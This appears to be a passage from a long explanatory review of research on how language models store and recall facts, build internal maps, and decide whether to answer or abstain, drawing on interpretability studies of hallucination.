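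Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. When the network processes that token, "Needle" in "Space Needle", it has not yet reached the words that ask for a city, so it must be retrieving information about the Space Needle in general. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which works on each token separately, and little came from attention.

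In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the rest of the process in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed with the correct fact, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). They found three steps.

1. Enrichment. At the last token of the subject's name, the early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject. When the researchers translated the internal state for "Iron Man" into the words it most favoured, they got "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", among others. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 top words for a typical subject also turned up in Wikipedia passages about it.
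2. Passing on the relation. The words "is owned by" send information to the final token, where the model will make its prediction.
3. Extraction. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick one attribute from the enriched subject and carries it to the final token.

The researchers tested each step by disabling it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final token's attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking its attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The extraction step also matters. Just before it, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens, and in 68% of cases attention in at least one layer moved it to the top.

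#### Where recall goes wrong

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to wrong ones. They attributed an error to enrichment if the true answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary while the network processed the subject, and to extraction if it did.

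| Model | Accuracy | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Enrichment tended to fail for little-known subjects, often producing nonsensical answers. Extraction tended to fail when the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Extraction errors were also easier to undo. Adding random noise to the input made the model rank the true answer above the wrong one in 55% of attempts for extraction errors, compared with 14% for enrichment errors.

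The 1% threshold is loose, though. For Llama-2 it allows 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "France" could easily be among them for any subject with a French-sounding name, even if the model doesn't have the fact. Extraction may therefore cause fewer errors than the results suggest. Yu and colleagues didn't look for natural failures of the middle step. The blocking experiment suggests that in such a failure the model would have the subject's attributes but would be missing part of the question.

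The three steps describe older models, and some later models recall facts differently. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Llama 3.1-8B resembles the GPT models, while most models in the Qwen family depend on early attention layers to recall facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. These sets were often small, with gaps between the layers. Enrichment still took several steps, but most layers could be skipped for any one fact.

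### Common and rare facts

Enrichment can only add what training has stored, and training stores frequent facts better than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models at the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

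To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves made the difference. People, by contrast, did best on questions about rare facts, but they had the background text in front of them, so their results are better evidence of how hard the questions are than of how human memory works.

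Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Their extrapolation used models from 2022 and assumed that nothing would change except size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked the title, authors, year, journal and identifier of each reference and scored it from 0 to 1. For 16 models with known sizes, the scores roughly followed this formula:

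quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Together, P and S account for 60% of the variation in scores. In the middle of the score range, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.22 higher, and scores are about 0.08 higher on a topic with ten times as many scholarly works.

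Smith and colleagues suggest that interference between facts explains the pattern. If a network has to store many more than N facts in N dimensions, their internal patterns must overlap. Two random patterns overlap by about 1/√N, so four times as many dimensions would halve the overlap. Facts that come up often leave a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal stands out from the overlap with the others. The researchers present this as motivation for the formula rather than a proof, and they didn't measure interference inside the models.

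The result helps explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. If interference is the cause, a model can recall a paper only if it appears often enough for its signal to rise above the noise. Several appearances aren't enough, and the number needed depends on the size of the model. But the prompt required ten references and no commentary, which left the models little room to decline. Chatbots that are free to say they don't know may invent references much less often.

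#### Stored but out of reach

A model may have stored a rare fact even if it answers a question about it incorrectly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They tested storage by giving the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asking it to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article. Two asked for the part of the fact that comes later in the article, and two for the part that comes first.

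By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. The gap between storage and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without a reasoning trace, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. So of every 100 rare facts, it had failed to store about 5 or 6 and had stored another 35 that it couldn't reliably recall without a reasoning trace.

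Some of this gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 81% of the time. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, even when few people read the page, so the 95% figure for stored facts doesn't carry over to the birthdays of private citizens, which a model may never have seen.

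Even so, reasoning traces seemed to help models recall facts they had stored. When GPT-5 and other reasoning models wrote a trace before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues compare the effect to having a name on the tip of one's tongue and finding it by thinking of related things.

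### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models often can't reverse facts this way. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order.

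When questions followed the order of the training text, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time when asked for a name and 50% of the time when asked for a description. When the order was reversed, accuracy was 0.1% or less, and the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Using larger models, adding more paraphrases and including examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

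In the study's best-known test, GPT-4 could name a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for 79% of 1,000 celebrities. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. The two percentages come from different sets of questions, because the researchers asked the reverse question only about the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. On those pairs, its success rate fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-4 may also have learned in post-training to avoid questions about private individuals, but base models showed the same asymmetry.

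GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence was in its prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores the fact rather than from an inability to make the inference. This may be because the network recalls attributes by adding them to the subject's name as it reads the name. Sentences that begin with "Tom Cruise" train it to add "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to his name, but not to add "Tom Cruise" to hers.

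Models newer than those of 2023 still have this problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that ordinary next-token training still produced almost no correct reversals. Developers can get around this by changing the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversals. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested another method, in which the model sees a sentence with some words blanked out and must predict the complete sentence. This raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45%, but accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never blanked out whichever name came first in the sentence.

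They then looked for signs that the repaired model stored each fact as a single record it could use in either direction, but found none. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked about as different as two unrelated facts, and a simple classifier could not tell the two kinds of pair apart. Training appears to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction, although the test could not have detected a more complicated link between the two records.

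For real facts in recent models, the gap is much smaller. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and that a reasoning trace narrowed the difference from 9 points to 2. Well-known facts presumably appear in both orders in the training text. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which the researchers take as evidence that models associate the two items in both directions. A simpler possibility is that the model uses a one-way record to check each option, for example by recalling where Oasis played its first gig and comparing that with the club in the question.

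### What can happen and what usually happens

Most common sense is general knowledge, rather than facts about particular people or places. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova et al., 2022) tested models on this knowledge by comparing the probabilities they gave to two sentences with the roles swapped. Models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", than to an impossible one, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was more likely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

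One plausible reason for the difference is that writers rarely report what is normal. A boy tutoring his nanny is more newsworthy than a nanny tutoring a boy, so frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in life. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying something, hardly appear in text at all. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on the wording, which makes it a noisy measure of what the model has learned about events. Some of the likely-unlikely pairs are also hard for people to judge.

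The study predates ChatGPT and used models with little post-training. Researchers have mostly tested newer chatbots on other tasks, such as the everyday choices in TrapQA. The best of these chatbots clearly have a great deal of knowledge about ordinary events, but they can still answer from a familiar association instead of using it.

### From lists of moves to maps

Unlike a collection of facts about a city, a map lets a person work out routes that nobody has described. Researchers have tested whether next-token training can produce something like a map, using games and street networks because their rules are known exactly.

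The classic case is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list the moves but don't show the board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers could also read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match.

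Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, objected that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In their example, a version of Connect 4, two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

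They proposed a harder test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that keeps track of the position should allow the same continuations after both. They tried this on transformers they had trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N NW NE". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly altered shortest routes, and a third from random walks through the city.

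Nearly all the models' next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But the models did badly on the harder test. The map implied by the random-wandering model's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors alone would not explain these flaws, because adding the same number of random errors to correct routes gave a much better map.

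The models also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same kind of model and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random wanderings. They found a distinct internal pattern for almost every intersection. To test whether the model used these patterns, they picked two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at one, they replaced that intersection's pattern with the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted random patterns.

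The model also represented the streets. When the researchers activated the pattern for an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. For 93%, the correct pattern was among the five that grew most. A separate signal indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

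The model that produced the strange map sometimes failed to track the current position. It represented about 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns in a small part of the network. The training data contained very few long rides that were still far from their destination. On such rides, the signal for the current position weakened, and the model could represent a wrong intersection instead. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the continuation test rose from 0.52 to only 0.69, where 1 is perfect, so tracking the position may not be the model's only problem.

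The table combines results from the two studies. The continuation score is the one on Vafa and colleagues' harder test.

| Routes used for training | Continuation score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections that the internal activity identifies at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

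So Vafa and colleagues were largely right about two of their models and probably too harsh on the third. The models' training data mattered more than how well they predicted the next turn. In Othello too, a model trained on random synthetic games did well on the continuation test, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Good players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can imitate them without learning the rest.

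Vafa and other colleagues extended the criticism to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the orbits of planets, then gave it a small amount of new data on a related task and looked at how it extrapolated. The model could predict orbits, but it didn't favour Newton's forces when it extrapolated, as a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should. In Othello, the same method suggested that models tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the full board. Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping in the taxi model, alongside its accurate map. The grouping helped somewhat there, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits can still choose a legal turn.

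None of these models learned from ordinary language, so they show what next-token training can produce, but not what it has produced in chatbots. The evidence on language models themselves is more limited. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read approximate coordinates for place names, and approximate dates for historical figures and events, from the internal activity of Llama 2. This shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Beckmann and colleagues could likewise predict latitude and longitude almost perfectly in the taxi model, but did not show that the model relied on them. When Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about the seating of three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the continuation test. It often judged the same further statement differently depending on how the earlier clues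 were stated, even when those clues allowed the same seating arrangements.

### Knowledge without experience, sources or dates

The taxi model's map would fit an imaginary city with the same layout equally well, because nothing in its training connects the patterns to asphalt or traffic. A chatbot trained only on text is in a similar position, except that its text also describes what streets look like and what people do on them. A model can learn a lot from descriptions. Vafa and colleagues mention work by Patel and Pavlick in which larger language models learned to connect words such as "north" to locations in a simple grid and then applied them to new grids. The models linked words to a layout, but they still had no experience of walking north. Perception would help a model with some questions, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door, but not with others, such as a stranger's date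 of birth.

The differences between a model and a reference work matter more for hallucination than the similarities. An encyclopaedia or a database can keep a source beside each entry. Pretraining doesn't record which page changed which parameters, so information from a careful biography and from a forum rumour is stored in the same way. A chatbot without a search tool can still name a source if asked, but it has to produce the name from memory like any other fact. People also forget where they learned things, though they can often remember having looked something up.

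A model's parameters also stop changing when training ends. Unless a chatbot searches the web, its answers can't reflect later events, such as a minister resigning or a benefit going up. This may help explain the outdated figures in Full Fact's tests.

Correcting a single entry is also harder. Meng and colleagues altered one layer of GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of such edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that such edits carried over poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, for instance, the model had learned to put one word after another rather than a new fact about Canada. Geva and colleagues note that other researchers have changed facts by editing layers where the facts did not seem to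 be stored, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

For ordinary questions, the direction of the question and the obscurity of the fact now seem to affect a model's recall much more than the choice of words. The review by Mahowald and colleagues reported that earlier models' knowledge depended on how a question was phrased. Calderon and colleagues later found no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons between questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions. Both versions were short and clear, so odder phrasings might still cause trouble.

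The claim that language models lack knowledge of the world is therefore false as a blanket statement, since a model can recall most of a large sample of Wikipedia facts. The claim is true of perception and action for models trained only on text, and partly true of internal maps, which depend heavily on the training data. Two narrower limits bear on hallucination. Models store fewer facts about topics that the training text rarely covers, and they have trouble recalling some of the facts they do store.

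## How a model decides between answering and admitting ignorance

A model that can't recall a fact can abstain instead of inventing one. To abstain at the right times, it needs an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be correct, and that signal has to affect what it writes. Models do have such signals, but the signals are cruder than early results suggested, and a model can still answer when its signal weighs against answering.

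### Signals of accuracy

The classic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. This calibration improved with model size but got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

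For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, on tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming. The method worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question, presumably because disagreement among them suggests guessing.

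A second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know". The researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often its own answers would be right. When trained only on trivia, the model could partly distinguish the programming and arithmetic questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its predicted probabilities were far from its actual accuracy. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document that addressed the question.

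In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tried to predict the errors of 14 models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Carmichael found that, on average, 60.3% of the probes' signal disappeared after controlling for the confidence already visible in the output probabilities. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. The remaining signal matters most for hallucination because it can reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

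### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues used the tracing method that revealed the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how the same model decides whether to answer. When they gave it only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contains an unfamiliar name, Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The model's parameters were the same both times, but post-training had taught it to behave differently as an assistant.

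In the chat version, features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features got some of their activation from features that are active in almost any chat, which suggests that declining is the default. They got the rest from features for unfamiliar names.

The researchers then asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. With that group weak or inactive, the push towards naming a sport led the model to answer "Basketball".

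Interventions in the real model mostly supported this account. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

#### A familiar name and an unknown paper

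The mechanism suggests how a model could hallucinate without outside interference. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

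In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer. So the model appears to have answered because it recognised the person, although the question required it to recall a paper. Given that it answered, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess.

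Lindsey and colleagues treat this as a partial explanation. They needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. Contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline. Something missing from the diagrams must also contribute to the decision.

### Recognising a name

Researchers had already found the link between recognition and refusal in smaller models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, to look for features that separated the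 two groups at the last token of the name.

One feature was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan", and to the film title "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men". It was also active more often for songs released after the model's training data ended.

The researchers had found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, but the features also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model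 invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a detector for familiar names, presumably because it helps with prediction, and post-training connects that detector to refusals.

The features also affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature weakens the attention that performs the extraction step, even for names the model knows.

The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Gemma model, the interventions were about twice the size of the normal activity in those layers, so they are better evidence of what effects the features can have than of how large those effects usually are. Asking the model directly was also a poor way to detect the signal. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted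 its answer only a little.

A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong, so the researchers also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers when the chat model did answer. The best one in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the same feature was active in passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

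### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how often familiarity misleads a model. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago. The internal process may be much the same in both cases.

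Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 incomplete factual statements and divided its wrong completions into two groups. They blocked the attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. An example of an unassociated error is giving a random city as the birthplace of someone who doesn't appear in the model's training data.

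| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of completions, least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of completions, most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC of existing detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training the model to refuse such cases | 33% | 82% |

Existing methods detected unassociated errors well, but they ranged from useless to mediocre at detecting associated ones. Training the model to decline to answer also worked better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. For the most popular subjects, about 29% of the errors were associated (14 ÷ 48), so people who ask mainly about famous people and places would encounter them fairly often.

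The cutoff between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary, and errors that depend heavily on the subject's name will resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers defined the groups. To check for this, they disturbed other parts of the process, including the early processing of the name, and these errors still behaved like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. The Karpathy case looks similar, although his name led to a paper from the right field rather than to a fact about him.

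### The margin between answering and abstaining

Knowing that a model carries a signal doesn't explain how that signal loses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the first word of a reply, a model has given every token a score, called a logit, that it then converts into a probability. The researchers collected tokens that open replies such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", put them in an abstaining set A, and put all other tokens in an answering set C. For a prompt x, the margin is

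Δ(x) = highest logit in C − highest logit in A

The margin compares the model's most likely answering token with its most likely abstaining token. If the margin is zero or higher, the model leans towards answering. Each additional point multiplies the odds of the answering token over the abstaining token by about 2.7. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

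The questions came from three collections, each with both answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones are open questions with no definite answer in the first collection, questions about passages that don't contain the answer in the second, and questions that need several documents, with a necessary one missing, in the third. On average, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they could not answer. They still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

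#### Which components decide

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a dial between 0 and 1 to every attention head (a unit of the attention mechanism) and every feed-forward sublayer. They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every dial up in one run and down in another. Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. The components whose dials did not make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

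The timing of the contributions suggests that abstention fails when the shift away from answering comes too late. On unanswerable questions, the running total favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. The total then dropped sharply when the model abstained, but when it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and only then dropped. Components that the researchers call commitment-promoting were concentrated in earlier layers than those they call abstention-promoting.

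Those names are somewhat misleading because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the procedure sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by which way they push overall. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), the opposite of what we would expect if these components only pushed towards answering. The margin also became much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components carry much of the information about which questions are answerable. The picture of an early push and a late, weak correction fits the running totals but oversimplifies what each component does.

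Strengthening the components that promote abstention doesn't help much either. Moderate strengthening cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models were already declining almost a third of the answerable questions, so they needed to become better at distinguishing the two kinds of question more than they needed to become more cautious.

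#### Reading the circuit directly

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to make the decision instead. The table gives average accuracy across the ten models.

| How the decision is made | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 69.2% |
| A classifier reading an equal number of random components outside the circuit | 69.4% |
| HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full internal activity | 79.2% |
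| A classifier reading the circuit | 81.4% |

The classifier beat the model's own margin by 12.2 points and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The researchers tuned the classifier's cutoff but left the margin's at zero, which could account for some of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also rose, by 8.2 points. The comparison with random components also shows that the classifier's performance depends on which components it reads. However, HaMI came within about two points, so the circuit is a compact source of the signal but not the only one.

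The model adds up the contributions of all its components, which loses some of the information. The classifier takes each contribution as a separate input. On two question sets it was not trained on, it still beat the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average.

All of this concerns questions that nobody could answer from the prompt or from existing knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as when a minor politician's birthday is. A model could be good at detecting that a document is missing but bad at detecting gaps in what it learned in training.

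### A model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) tests models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some cover facts, either well known or obscure, from before the end of the models' training data. The rest cover later events.

The main subject, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 it declined were about later events, and nearly all the questions about later events mention a year. The model declined none of the obscure questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor instead of Rod Steiger. So this model seems to decline when a question looks too recent, and rarely because it lacks a fact.

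The model's confidence was also a weak guide to whether its answers were correct. The average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, with a large overlap. Refusals also had high probabilities, because the model had a standard opening for them, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Kazei found a direction in the model's late activity that distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, then pushed the activity along it toward refusal just before the model began to write. Of 30 replies that had been wrong, nearly all then opened with words from a refusal, but only about 30% ended as refusals. In the others, the model started to hedge and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with those words, without changing the internal activity, had about the same effect. A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 other refusals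 into wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers in a third group stayed correct. The direction therefore controls how a reply opens but has little influence on whether the model has the fact.

Qwen seems to work the opposite way from Haiku, attempting an answer by default and refusing only when a special trigger is present. Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked wrong answers in general and found none. This fits the idea that a wrong answer comes from the ordinary answering process when a fact is missing. But the features captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so the search could have missed one.

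Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined 37% and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. All three had about the same overall accuracy. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, which would also reconcile the findings with those of Ferrando and colleagues. Pretraining may give many models a way to recognise names, while each developer's post-training determines whether they refuse to answer when they don't recognise one.

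The labels are a weak point, because Qwen graded all the models' answers, including its own. A second automated grader with web search gave Qwen's answers largely similar but stricter grades.

### Self-knowledge or familiarity

A model's estimate of its own accuracy could simply reflect how hard a question is in general, just as a teacher who has never met a student can still predict fairly well which exam questions the student will miss. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it by comparing two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. The models were slightly better at predicting their own success than each other's.

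Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some using the model's own internal activity as it read the question and others using a different model's activity as it read the same question. On the standard tests, the probes using the model's own activity did no better. The researchers suspect this is because models mostly get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge a model had. The result is a good reason to doubt claims of self-knowledge based on such tests, but it doesn't show that models lack it.

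Kazei compared probes of the models' internal activity with predictions based only on a question's text, subject and expected difficulty. Internal activity added only 2.4 percentage points to predictions of Qwen's accuracy on the new test, and on the obscure questions alone it did slightly worse than the simpler predictions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, it added 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. Most of Llama's signal also transferred between sets of questions. Question difficulty can't easily explain that, so Llama's internal activity probably carries substantial information about its accuracy.

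Training may be the reason. Llama 3's developers identified questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Three model families are too few to establish the cause, but the explanation is plausible because this training rewards a model for distinguishing facts it has from facts it lacks.

Researchers have also tested self-knowledge by altering a model's internal activity and asking whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can sometimes detect and correctly name a concept that researchers have inserted. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They found that the models could detect something unusual but could not reliably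 identify it, and made up concepts instead. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the ability comes from post-training, and disabling the directions associated with refusal improves detection by about 50%. The improvement suggests that training a model to refuse can also make it less likely to report what it detects. None of these experiments tested factual recall, so they provide only indirect evidence about hallucination.

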